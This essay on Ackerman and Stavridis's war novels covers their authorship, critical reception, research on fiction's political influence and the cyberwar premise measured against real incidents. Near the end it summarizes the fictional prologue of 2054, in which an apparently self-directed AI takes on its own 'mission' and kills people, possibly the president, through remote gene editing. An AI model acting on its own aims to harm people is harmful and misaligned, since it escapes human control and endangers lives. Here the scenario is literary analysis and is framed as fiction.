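# Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis's novels 2034 and 2054: cyberwar, artificial intelligence and conflict between the United States and China

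## The authors, the trilogy and the tradition of cautionary war fiction

Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former US Marine officer, and James Stavridis, a retired US Navy admiral, have written three novels together about conflicts later this century. In *2034* (2021) Chinese superiority in cyberwar leads to a nuclear war between China and the United States. In *2054* (2024) a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) helps push a divided United States towards civil war, and in *2084* (2026) countries near the equator attack richer ones over climate change. The two men call the books cautionary fiction, meaning stories of a disaster that they hope will help readers avoid it, and deny that they are making predictions.

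### The two authors

Ackerman, who is 46, grew up in Los Angeles, London and Washington. He studied literature and history at Tufts University in Massachusetts and earned a master's degree at its Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. From 2003 he served eight years in the Marine Corps as an infantry and special operations officer, with five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2004, during the Second Battle of Fallujah, he led a rifle platoon of 45 men. One morning the platoon woke in a store surrounded by insurgents. Ackerman, though wounded, went out under fire to drag other Marines to safety, organized four medical evacuations, and had his men blow out the back wall of the building. Twenty-five of them were wounded, but everyone escaped. He received the Silver Star and a Purple Heart. In Afghanistan he later advised a 700-man commando battalion that hunted senior Taliban leaders, and he also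 worked with a paramilitary branch of the CIA.

His civilian career has included politics, journalism and fiction. He was chief operating officer of Americans Elect, an organization that tried to hold a national online primary for the 2012 presidential election, and then a White House Fellow under President Obama. He reported on the Syrian civil war from Istanbul. The narrator of his first novel, *Green on Blue* (2015), is a low-ranking Afghan militiaman. His second, *Dark at the Crossing* (2017), was a finalist for the National Book Award. *2034* also shows war from the other side, with a Chinese admiral and an Iranian brigadier among its main characters.

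Stavridis spent 37 years in the Navy and finished as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the first naval officer in that post. He was dean of the Fletcher School from 2013 to 2018. According to Penguin Random House's page for the third novel, *2084*, he is now vice chair of the investment firm Carlyle Group, chair of the board of the Rockefeller Foundation, a military analyst for CNN and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He also sits on the board of Fortinet, a cybersecurity company, which is relevant to his warnings about cyberattacks.

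### How the novels came about

Stavridis had the idea first. He said in an interview with Publishers Weekly, *Very Dark Scenarios*, that nearly a decade earlier he had begun to see three large problems ahead: relations between the United States and China, cybersecurity together with AI, and climate. In the fall of 2018 he took his plan for a novel about a war with China to Scott Moyers, his editor at Penguin Press. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021), Moyers told Stavridis that he wasn't a novelist, but said he knew one.

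Moyers also edited Ackerman, and suggested the idea to him over lunch without knowing that the two men were already friends. They had met through the Fletcher School, where Stavridis later invited Ackerman to spend a semester as writer-in-residence. The Los Angeles Times reported that Ackerman studied there while Stavridis was dean, but Ackerman told the podcast of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that he had been a student before Stavridis's time. Ackerman had never written with anyone and did not want to end up "arguing about adjectives with the Supreme Allied Commander", so they agreed to try a single chapter. It became the opening of *2034*, which depicts a naval incident. *In '2034,' an Admiral and a Marine Combat Veteran Imagine the Next World War* (Seck, 2021) reports Ackerman's comparison of this incident to the Gulf of Tonkin affair, which drew the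 United States into Vietnam.

They have used the same method since. Stavridis sketches the broad outline, then the two meet to plan each chapter in detail. Ackerman writes the first draft, leaving notes where he wants Stavridis to fill something in. The chapter goes back and forth until both think it solid, and then they start the next. Ackerman gave an example of Stavridis's suggestions in Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near*. Ackerman had shown one character reading a trashy pulp novel, and Stavridis suggested that the man also be reading Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, to make him harder to categorize.

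Penguin Press published *2034* on March 9, 2021. WIRED had already given its whole February issue to the book and was running the first part online in six installments, according to Penguin Random House's announcement, *"2034" Novel by Ackerman and Stavridis Launched with WIRED Magazine Takeover*. The novel entered the New York Times bestseller list at number six. *2054* followed on March 12, 2024. Ackerman and Stavridis originally planned the second book to be about AI and cyber, and added the civil conflict later.

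The third novel, *2084*, came out on May 12, 2026, according to NetGalley's *2084* (2026), an advance listing for reviewers. In the novel, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia lead an alliance of equatorial countries, the Reparationists, which want to resettle most of their people on northern land in the United States. When talks with China and the United States fail, they send a fleet and attack the American mainland by surprise. An AI system plans their campaign. In the review *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, Zacks, a former CIA counterterrorism official, dwells on how unstable the alliances are. China deserts the United States at the last minute, while Florida, by then largely under water and no longer part of the Union, switches to the American side.

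### Caution and prediction

Both authors had written nonfiction and could have set out these dangers in a policy book. Stavridis explained why they chose fiction in a March 2024 conversation, Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024). He said that readers think about an idea more deeply when a character has to live with it, and that a novelist doesn't have to footnote everything. A novel could also reach more people. He said a good policy book might find a thousand readers, whereas he thought 300,000 or 400,000 people had read *2034*. That figure is a rough estimate from an interested party, not a sales count, but it is believable for a bestseller.

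Making his case for fiction, Ackerman told the Los Angeles Times that Pearl Harbor, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and arguably the coronavirus pandemic were all failures of imagination, which makes imagining disasters a matter of national security. Stavridis told Seck that the Cold War never became a nuclear war partly because both sides had imagined the result so thoroughly.

Tom Clancy's 1994 bestseller *Debt of Honor* ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol, but the novel did nothing to stop the September 11 attacks seven years later. Many people had read about such an attack, but officials had no reason to treat it as more pressing than the many other dangers novelists had imagined. During the Cold War, fear of nuclear war surely restrained the American and Soviet governments, but they also had warning systems, treaties, spies and some luck, so we can't know what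 difference *Dr. Strangelove* made.

The line between warning and prediction is also harder to hold than the authors suggest. If the event does not happen, a forecast has failed, but a warning may have worked. Yet when Publishers Weekly pointed out that *2034* mentions a one-term Pence presidency, Stavridis answered that readers forgive mistakes in tactical detail but the strategic themes have to hold up, and that his had. He cited tension between the United States and China, the rise of India, and the growing importance of AI and biotechnology. He was thus claiming to have forecast these developments, if only in outline. The publisher goes further and advertises *2084* as a "chilling prophecy".

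### Cold War models and useful fiction

Stavridis has often named his models. The idea for *2034* came from Mark Rascovich's *The Bedford Incident* (1963), in which an American destroyer hunts a Soviet submarine in the North Atlantic until the captain's character decides the outcome. Stavridis wanted the same pressure on a larger scale, with China as the adversary. He listed other works for the Carnegie Council: Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), whose characters wait in Australia for the fallout of a nuclear war to reach them; *The Third World War* (1978) by the British general Sir John Hackett; Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986); and above all Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). He said they were all meant to frighten people away from a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

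That description suits Shute and Kubrick better than Clancy, who let NATO fight the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons and come out ahead. Stavridis seems to see the difference too, because in the same conversation he bristled at comparisons between *2034* and Clancy's work. He said that Clancy's good guys win in the end, while in *2034* the only villain is war. Hackett wanted readers to support stronger conventional forces. Writers can therefore use cautionary war stories to argue for either disarmament or a bigger army.

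The contemporary novels closest to the trilogy are those of P. W. Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a former journalist. Their *Ghost Fleet* (2015) also describes a war between the United States and China in the Pacific. Singer and Cole call their approach useful fiction, or fictional intelligence (FICINT), and promote it through their company, Useful Fiction. They base their stories on research into real trends and write them to inform planners and the public about future conflict. Neither Ackerman nor Stavridis used their work as a model. Ackerman told Seck that he had not read *Ghost Fleet*, and Stavridis called Singer and Cole's books readable but said they were not foremost in his thoughts.

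The two pairs differ most clearly in how they treat technology. Singer and Cole's endnotes in *Ghost Fleet* cite published sources on real weapons and tactics like those in the novel. Stavridis enjoys fiction partly because it doesn't need footnotes, and he and Ackerman decided to explain as little of the technology as they could. Ackerman compares this to historical novels, in which nobody writing about the 1800s stops to explain how people made bread. The choice probably makes for better characters, but skeptical readers of *2034* have to rely mainly on Stavridis's reputation when judging whether a weapon is feasible, which readers of *Ghost Fleet* can check through its endnotes.

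### Effects on readers and officials

*Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), published by Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave's theory of how novels could influence foreign policy. They think people build "synthetic experiences" from what they read and watch, and that these mix with real knowledge and sometimes displace it. They doubt that audiences discard a story's fiction and keep its facts. Experiments give the theory some support, but the results vary a good deal with the audience and the subject.

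Charli Carpenter and Kevin L. Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested whether science fiction explains public fear of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They summarized the work in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a set of popular films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed opinions. Neither the order nor the name made a significant difference overall. Only people who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and their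 opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. Since people choose their own films, some other trait could explain why these fans are more opposed in general. The effect of question order is better evidence that science fiction influences opinion, but it concerns a small group.

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found larger effects by giving people the fiction itself. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 people of college age to groups. In the first experiment, some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series about young rebels in unjust societies, and watched scenes from the film version. These participants were about eight percentage points more likely than people who saw nothing to say that political violence could be justified. Violent clips from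 *The Fast and the Furious* had no such effect, and news footage of the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014 had little. Jones and Paris found no sign that the stories lowered trust in politics.

This result is awkward for writers of cautionary fiction about civil conflict, including Ackerman and Stavridis, who wrote *2054* to warn Americans away from political violence. The dark political stories tested made violence easier to defend. But those stories had heroes who rebel against a cruel elite, and a thriller told from several sides, with senior officials among its heroes, may well have a different effect.

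More recent work suggests that the topic matters too. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used generative AI to imagine a personal story where a distant policy risk affected them directly. On the cybersecurity of satellites, this shifted their attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) compared with a short ready-made story, and by 0.67 compared with a placebo task. On science funding, the shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that opinions on satellites were less settled, since science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. If they are right, a novel about naval cyberwar could change minds more than one about climate change. But the participants helped create stories about themselves, which readers of a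 printed novel can't do.

The best-known real case is *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that ABC broadcast in 1983 to more than 80 million Americans, and the evidence of its influence is mixed. Researchers telephoned random samples across the country just before and just after the broadcast, and examined the messages that reached the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. According to *Before and after the day after*, the film changed neither views of nuclear war nor the size of the antinuclear movement. The one surprise was a boost for President Reagan. Reagan had seen the film in advance, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents the film as one reason his Cold War strategy shifted. The same article records that his government deployed Pershing missiles in Europe after the broadcast, and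 that a series of crises had shaken it that autumn, so the film's effect cannot be isolated. Clancy is a similar case. Jones and Paris cite evidence from Daniel and Musgrave that his novels shaped parts of foreign policymaking under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. If fiction about war has political effects, they may come more through a few powerful readers than through the public at large.

Ackerman and Stavridis have readers in the military. On October 20, 2026, Matt Gallagher, a fellow novelist and veteran who is writer-in-residence at the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict, put the trilogy first on the institute's reading list, *Imagine and Adapt*, and called it the "gold standard of the genre". However, the works he reports cadets reading are different ones, including *White Sun War*, a novel about Taiwan by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, and a novelette by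 N. K. Jemisin.

None of the researchers above used *2034*, *2054* or *2084*, and there seems to be no published test of the trilogy's effect on anyone, though such a test is feasible. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose putting people into simulated versions of a future technology, varying one feature at a time and measuring what they think and do. They concede that the method faces serious threats to its validity, and they think this is why experimenters have been slow to adopt it.

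### The scenario as evidence

The novels also contain claims about how a war could start, which have to be judged differently from the books' effect on readers. A well-made scenario can show that a chain of events is possible, in that each step could follow from the one before, given what the people involved know and want. A planner can then look for the step that is easiest to prevent. Stavridis has this in mind when he talks of reverse engineering a catastrophe.

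A scenario cannot show how likely its chain of events is. Suppose a plot needs five events in a row, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have occurred. The chance of all five happening is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, even though each step is likely. Every further detail lowers the figure but also makes the story more vivid and easier to believe. War could still be likely when the plot is improbable, because a novel follows only one of the many chains of events that could lead to it.

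Novelists also choose a scenario for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. Ackerman wanted to exploit his characters' mistakes and strained relationships, so they err when the story needs them to, and a novel in which competent officials quickly defused the crisis would not sell. Stavridis still holds a high security clearance for his advisory work, and he told Publishers Weekly that the hardest part of turning his career into fiction was staying well within classification limits, so readers cannot treat the military detail as a leak.

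## 2034: the cyber-surprise scenario and how critics and analysts judged it

In *2034*, a quarrel over a fishing boat grows into a nuclear war within a few months, though no government sets out to fight one. At each stage someone makes a choice that looks reasonable given their beliefs, which are usually wrong.

### From a burning trawler to Shanghai

On March 12, 2034, Commodore Sarah Hunt leads three American destroyers through the South China Sea on a freedom-of-navigation patrol. US warships make these patrols through waters that China claims, to show that Washington regards them as international. Hunt sees an unflagged trawler with smoke pouring from its bridge and goes to help. The boat, the *Wen Rui*, carries advanced Chinese communications technology, and her boarding party refuses to give it back. New York Journal of Books' *2034* and American University's *Book Review of 2034* both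 explain that China had put the trawler in her path as bait.

The same day, Major Chris "Wedge" Mitchell, a Marine pilot, loses control of his F-35 while testing stealth technology near Iranian airspace, and the plane carries him into Iran. Lin Bao, the Chinese defense attaché in Washington, telephones the White House and offers to have Iran release the pilot if the Americans return the boat. The talks fail. China then shuts down the White House's systems and the East Coast's power, disables the destroyers' computers and radios, and attacks the ships. In his *Book Review* for Air University's journal on the Indo-Pacific, Caleb Nelson writes that two of the destroyers sink and the third limps back to Japan. Stavridis and the New York Journal of Books reviewer say, more loosely, that the whole flotilla sinks.

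American leaders send the Seventh Fleet, still assuming that a large enough force will prevail, although they cannot counter the weapon that disabled the first three ships. The weapon works again, and by Nelson's count China sinks 37 of 40 vessels, including two aircraft carriers.

In *2034, Part VI*, an installment of the novel that ran in WIRED, China's defense minister, Chiang, turns to Taiwan. Under his plan, four carrier groups hide for three weeks using stealth materials, false satellite signals and what the novel calls cyber cloaking, then close in on the island. Chiang expects Taiwan's legislature to vote to dissolve itself when the fleet appears, without a shot fired. The American president, an unnamed independent, responds by threatening a nuclear strike in a televised speech. She has kept that passage from much of her cabinet.

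Hardly anyone thinks she means it. Sandeep Chowdhury, her deputy national security adviser, tells a colleague that they will never go through with it. Lin Bao, who now commands one of the carrier groups, reassures Chiang that the Americans can't attack China over a vote someone else has taken. He adds that they can't locate his fleet and that a nuclear weapon so close to Taipei would wreck the port. These are decent arguments against a strike on the fleet, but Lin Bao does not consider that the Americans might strike the Chinese mainland.

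Russia makes the next choice. A Russian naval officer in the same installment reasons that once the Americans have used a nuclear weapon, nobody will much care about some damaged cables or a seized strip of Poland. Russian ships in the Barents Sea first cut the undersea cables that carry most American internet traffic, which causes a nationwide power failure, closes airports and panics the markets. Chan (2021), reviewing *2034* for the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, writes that the Americans mistake this for a Chinese attack. The cable attack is one of the less technically plausible parts of the scenario, because the real cables between Europe and North America cross the Atlantic far south of the Barents Sea.

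The president then orders a strike on Zhanjiang, a port in southern China, with a tactical nuclear weapon, a type intended for military targets in a battle or theatre of war. Nelson puts the dead at about 10 million but notes that the novel is vague about casualties. That figure can't be right for such a weapon, since only about seven million people lived in the whole Zhanjiang district in 2020. China destroys San Diego and Galveston in reply, hoping to keep American forces away from Taiwan. Washington orders attacks on three Chinese cities, including Shanghai.

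India ends the war. Chowdhury's uncle, an Indian admiral, gives the two sides a private channel, and India backs its mediation with force by sinking Lin Bao's flagship, the *Zheng He*. In the attack it uses the same kind of cyber weapon as China, which nobody knew India had. The Americans try to call off their bombers, but Wedge, now free and flying again, reaches Shanghai in a crippled plane and dies dropping his bomb. Tens of millions of people die. China does not retaliate, and India emerges as the strongest power in the world.

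### Networks as a weakness

China wins its early battles through technological surprise, the sudden use of a capability that the other side did not know of or had not prepared for. The novel's first thesis is therefore that a force that depends on networks is helpless against an enemy who can switch them off, and that older equipment with no connections becomes an advantage. Hunt blames her defeat on a "cult of technology" among American officers. She later has a squadron of fighters stripped of its electronics so that China has nothing to hack when the pilots attack. Wedge, who complains at the start that he feels more like a technician than a pilot, proves well suited to this kind of mission.

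In a March 2021 book talk for the Carnegie Council (2021), a listener asked whether Hunt's phrase expressed the authors' own view. Ackerman said that he dislikes didactic books and that his characters hold many opinions, but he agreed that faith in superior technology can become a handicap. He described meeting, near the Syrian border, a former member of al-Qaeda in Iraq who boasted that his side had beaten the Americans with sticks and stones. The story supports a looser point than Hunt's, since insurgents in Iraq did not have to sink a carrier and instead wore down American forces over years.

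Reviewers of *2034* objected most often to the weapon. Bernstein (2021), in a post on a personal blog, mocks a war in which someone in China presses a button and three destroyers never fire a shot. He thinks the American solution is just as silly. Conaway (2021), a graduate student writing for the same Air University journal as Nelson, calls the technology a plot device for starting the escalation. John Nagl, a retired Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, liked the book much more, but Nagl (2021) doubts that American cyber defenses would be so vulnerable to surprise. Kathryn Urban, a graduate student who reviewed the novel for American University, says effortless Chinese control of American military networks seems far-fetched because China's known strengths are stealing intellectual property and manipulating opinion.

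Lynch and Morrison (2022) make a more interesting complaint in *The War We Dread* (War on the Rocks), which is that the novel shows the effects of cyberattacks but never how one works. Justin Lynch had worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Emma Morrison for the House Armed Services Committee. A reader might therefore conclude that the best defense is to use less technology, when improving its security could do more. They add that this lesson seems to apply only to America. India's sinking of the *Zheng He* is a partial answer, because China's networks fail there too. Still, the novel has almost nothing about ordinary defensive work, such as finding the flaw, repairing it and keeping backups, and a real navy would surely try all of that before it ripped the electronics out of its planes.

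Stavridis answered such doubts more broadly. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the world has perhaps 40 billion connected devices, each of which can give access to the others, and that no country can defend them all. He wants deterrence instead, arguing that China would be less likely to switch off the American power grid if it knew that doing so would bring a set of responses. For the same reason, he favors talks among the United States, China and Russia, and a separate US Cyber Force. Chan is less hopeful about agreements because, without a reasonable way to measure cyber weapons, nobody can count or limit them. In the novel, India's hidden capability poses a similar problem for deterrence, since it can't deter countries that don't know about it.

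Ackerman defended the scenario by telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that people grow complacent about cyber because they can't see it, and expect the next war to be decided like the last one. The newspaper gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers, allegedly Russian, got into the Treasury and Commerce departments and several other parts of the US government. The hack is a good example of undetected access, though the hackers were spying and shut nothing down.

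### Miscalculation and pride

The second thesis is that people cause the war through misjudgment and pride. It doesn't depend on the first, because a navy could blunder into a war over a trawler, or stay at peace if its leaders were careful, whether its cyber defenses were perfect or terrible.

In *2034*, a review for the National Defense University's journal PRISM, James Farwell (2022), a specialist in military studies at King's College London, treats leaders' judgment as the book's real subject. He argues that technology has changed the means of war but not its nature, so judgment still matters more than equipment. He finds the scenario plausible. *From the bookshelf* (2021), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, also traces the escalation to a series of mistakes. Washington underestimates Chinese technology and falls for a simple trap, Beijing responds with far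 too much force, and China provokes the nuclear strike because it does not know where the American red lines are. The novel complicates this last point, because Chiang has heard the president's threat and is biting his nails over it. His error was to design the encirclement before he knew where the line was, and afterwards he can't easily withdraw.

Pride also influences the Americans. Wedge's captivity becomes a social media cause, #FreeWedge, which Ackerman said pushes the president towards a harder line than she would have chosen. He compared her fear of looking weak to President Kennedy's, which he thinks led to mistakes in Vietnam. Stavridis added the example of the *USS Maine*, the battleship whose unexplained sinking in 1898 helped take the United States into war with Spain. He also said that small events can have large consequences, as when an official misses a meeting and nobody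 else there knows the one fact that would have changed the decision.

Stavridis told the journalist Peter Bergen on an Audible podcast that neither country would try to start a war but that they could miscalculate. Bergen recalled a similar incident from 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. The case shows that such incidents can happen easily, but also that leaders who want a way out can find one even after a death. In *2034*, however, the opening depends on China wanting the confrontation, so Ackerman and Stavridis's favorite comparison, with the European powers sleepwalking into the First World War, fits a little awkwardly.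 Urban thinks it unlikely that China would provoke a war on purpose to settle its claim to the South China Sea.

Nelson thinks the two theses interfere with each other. By the end, he writes, the reader has forgotten what started the war and remembers mainly that the United States should keep some simple bombs and planes. The reader does not end up wishing that Washington would stop ordering patrols near disputed islands. This seems mostly right, since the stripped-down squadron gets the heroic scenes while the decision to board the trawler, which would have been far easier to change, is forgotten. However, an Indian mediator whom Urban quotes does ask the Americans whether freedom of navigation in the South China Sea was worth it.

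Reviewers also disagreed about the nuclear exchange. Lynch and Morrison found it both a relief and terrifying to read about a nuclear war that stops short of ending the world. It terrified them because leaders who believe a nuclear war can stay limited may be more willing to start one. Conaway thinks this restraint is the least realistic part of the novel. He can't see China sparing Los Angeles and New York after losing Shanghai just because India reprimanded it. No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so experience can't settle the question. But Conaway is right that the ending undercuts the warning, because Ackerman and Stavridis spend most of the book showing that leaders can't control escalation, then have it stop when China has the most reason to continue.

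### The verdicts, and what the novel leaves out

Most military and intelligence readers recommended *2034*, some of them warmly. Nagl, writing in Joint Force Quarterly, finished it in 24 hours and said that every officer in the US military should read it. He called the story "sadly plausible" and pointed to the damage done by hubris, reliance on technology and a failure to understand the enemy. Martin Petersen, who once ran the CIA's Office of East Asian Analysis, gave it the top rating of four trench coats on the national security site The Cipher Brief. He admits in *Reviewing 2034* that the characters are a bit wooden, but recommends the book for its scenario. He compares Ackerman and Stavridis to Hector Bywater, a British writer whose 1925 novel imagined a surprise Japanese attack on the United States, and to Admiral Harry Yarnell, who showed in a 1932 exercise how such an attack on Pearl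 Harbor could succeed. Yarnell's exercise is the better precedent because he tested his plan with real aircraft that had to reach Hawaii undetected, whereas Ackerman and Stavridis did not have to make the weapon in *2034* work.

Newspapers and literary reviewers paid more attention to the characters. The Los Angeles Times headline called the novel a smart technothriller, a label that Stavridis rejects, and the article described Ackerman's style as elliptical and interior. The New York Journal of Books reviewer singled out Lin Bao and Qasem Farshad, the Iranian officer who interrogates Wedge, as convincing people where many thrillers offer caricatures. None of these reviewers wrote from inside China, so their praise for Lin Bao shows that he is a believable character but is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders reason as his superiors do. Neither country's leader uses the hotline in the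 novel, and The Strategist's reviewer noticed that China's president, who would chair the Central Military Commission and run such a crisis, does not appear at all.

The most damaging criticism of *2034*, a novel meant to make war frightening, is that its war isn't painful enough. Nelson complains that *2034* describes a nationwide blackout in a few flat sentences, and that nuclear war hardly touches the main characters. Wedge dies, Lin Bao is killed by his own government, and another character's ex-wife, whom he dislikes, dies in Galveston. The detail that struck Nelson as most real comes near the end, when a character wonders if he will be able to buy toothpaste in the United States. Conaway likewise wanted to hear from a doctor or a journalist, or from anyone at all in San Diego or Shanghai.

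Heidi Hart, a poet and scholar who describes herself as a pacifist, goes further in her Consequence Forum review, *2034*. She admires the writing but thinks Ackerman and Stavridis are nostalgic, if not for war, then for epic war films with jets, torpedoes and agonized commanders. She says they push aside climate change and the disorder in American politics to make room for that kind of story. The later novels take up both subjects, which suggests that the authors also saw the gaps, or at least planned to address them.

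Ackerman and Stavridis explained the missing armed services and the missing allies differently. Lynch and Morrison say a newcomer could think that only carrier groups and occasional cyberattacks decide wars, with no armies, air forces or satellites. Nagl, who served in the Army, noted that the main American villain is a former West Point football player. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that they wanted a quick read and that five main characters can't cover the whole world. Stavridis said that space is offstage but critical. The United States of 2034 has no allies left, which he called perhaps the darkest part of the scenario, and he said that building a network of partners was one of the main ways to avoid it. So he intended the absence of allies as a warning. Yet the novel barely shows how Japan, Australia and the rest drifted away, which would be the most useful part for a planner trying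 to prevent it.

### The cyber premise against the record

Readers can now judge the premise against five years of events that the first reviewers had not seen. The evidence is strongest for China's reach into American civilian infrastructure. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. In some cases the group had kept its access for at least five years. The hackers worked mostly with stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the systems, which made them hard to spot. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies responsibility. Such a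 disruption would resemble the blackout in the novel's first chapter, but Volt Typhoon did not switch anything off, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it could have.

There is much less evidence that an attack like the one on the destroyers is possible. There is no public case of anyone taking over a warship's weapons or taking control of a crewed fighter from its pilot. The closest parallel to Wedge's capture happened in 2011, when Iran obtained an American stealth drone and claimed to have misled it with false navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. Secret capabilities may exist, so the lack of public cases doesn't rule out such an attack. But China's weapon in the novel has to work on many different systems at the same time, including some that designers deliberately keep separate, and then work again on a fleet that has been warned.

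The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what cyberattacks add to a conventional war, and so far they have added less than *2034* would lead one to expect. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. Ukrainian forces kept fighting, using other means of communication, and soon had Starlink terminals as well. In December 2023 hackers wrecked much of the core network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers. Service returned within days, and the attack did not seriously hamper the armed forces. These cases suggest that the effects of cyberattacks fade as engineers repair the damage, whereas in the novel the plot determines how long they last. A country hit for the first time might do worse, though, because Ukraine had been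 under Russian cyberattack for years and had a lot of foreign help.

The war in Ukraine gives more support to Hunt's distrust of connected weapons, although the problem there was radio interference, not hacking. Russian jamming made some American satellite-guided shells so inaccurate that Ukrainian gunners largely stopped using them, and both armies now fly drones controlled through fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed. Control by wire is an old method that Germany used for its Goliath tracked mines in the Second World War. The US Navy made a more modest version of Hunt's choice in 2015, when its academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly out of concern about cyberattacks.

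AI has since made attacks cheaper and quicker. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many of the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. The agency said the methods were not new and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Stavridis's worry about billions of poorly defended devices, but it fits poorly with the idea of a weapon that no defense can stop.

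Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, comes closer to a technological surprise. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding new ones. A state that had such a model to itself could gain a sudden advantage, as China does in the novel. But seven months is a short lead, and cheap open models are spreading similar, if weaker, skills to everyone else. This makes India's unsuspected capability in the last chapters more believable than China's long monopoly. Anthropic gave Mythos first to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software, a use of superior technology that no one on Hunt's side considers.

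## 2054: the AI and singularity scenario and how it was received

Twenty years after the nuclear war of *2034*, neither China nor the United States dominates the world, and other powers compete with them in computing and biotechnology. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that he and Stavridis chose Brazil and Nigeria for their growing populations. They added Japan, whose population is shrinking, because Stavridis admires its plans to replace lost workers with robots and AI. *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* (2024), an article on Military.com, also lists India among these powers. The ending of *2034* had made India the natural successor to the two as the leading power, but one reader on Goodreads complained that the country is absent from *2054*.

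### A dead president and two versions of the truth

In *2054*, President Ángel Castro is in his third term, which the Constitution forbids today. His American Dream Party, whose supporters call themselves Dreamers, has near one-party rule. The remnants of the Republicans and Democrats have merged into the Democratic-Republican Party, whose supporters are called Truthers. The White House press secretary is now a cabinet member with a Department of Press.

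On March 12, 2054, the anniversary of the incident that started the war, Castro gives a speech in San Diego. He is about to announce something, probably a run for a fourth term, when he starts coughing, turns red and falls forward, clutching his chest. About an hour later, Karen Slake, the secretary of press, has her staff altering the footage and burying reports of illness so that he will seem to have stumbled after a rousing speech. She also asks Homeland Security for news of suspicious people at the border, because such stories are a reliable distraction. When the White House chief of staff, a retired admiral named John Hendrickson, asks her what happens if Castro dies, she answers that they will tell another story.

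Castro dies, and the deception comes out. The postmortem finds a hugely enlarged heart that hardly looks like one, according to the book blog Mal Warwick on Books. Suspicion falls on remote gene editing, which in the novel means altering a living person's cells from a distance. Senator Nat Shriver, the rising leader of the Truthers, already has a secret intelligence assessment on the subject. He got it from Julia Hunt, a Marine major on Hendrickson's staff and the adopted daughter of Sarah Hunt, the commodore in *2034*. The trail leads to the real inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, now 106, whom Julia Hunt has to find somewhere in the Amazon.

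The country divides over whether Castro was murdered or just died, and both sides take to the streets. *'2054' Explores America's Precarious Future in a World Dominated By AI* (Caltrider, 2023) describes military commanders who must decide whether to join or put down attempted coups in Washington. The crisis includes an insurrection at the Capitol, which reminded readers of January 6, 2021, but Ackerman recalled that he and Stavridis were already writing about the breakdown in Washington when the real attack happened. Stavridis said the attack strongly influenced those parts of the book.

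Slake's staff could have produced the government's lie about the speech with the software of 2024, without any breakthrough in AI. American campaigns now openly run AI-generated ads, and Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put spending on them in the November 2026 midterm elections at over 3,000 times the 2024 level. The novel is more perceptive about what follows a lie. The Truthers correctly say that the president was ill while the experts on television talk about exhaustion, and after that the government has little hope of convincing the Truthers of anything.

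### Who or what killed Castro

*2054* (Ackerman and Stavridis, 2024) opens with a prologue titled "Sentience", dated March 5, 2051, and written in fragments of English mixed with computer symbols. The speaker can't settle on a pronoun, or on whether it is a human or a machine. It processes trillions of facts, decides on "a mission" to avoid or optimize a disaster, enters one person's body and makes the cells grow instantly. It waits until a crowd is present, kills the person, and moves on to the next option.

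Castro also dies in front of a crowd, so the passage seems to describe either a plan for his murder or a rehearsal. It is the clearest sign that the novel contains an AI with its own aims. In WIRED's *we talked to scariest authors at work* (2024), Ackerman would say only that readers would be surprised by "who (or what)" was behind the assassination, and that they would ask whether killing a president could ever be appropriate. Mal Warwick finished the book unsure whether the killer was human or artificial.

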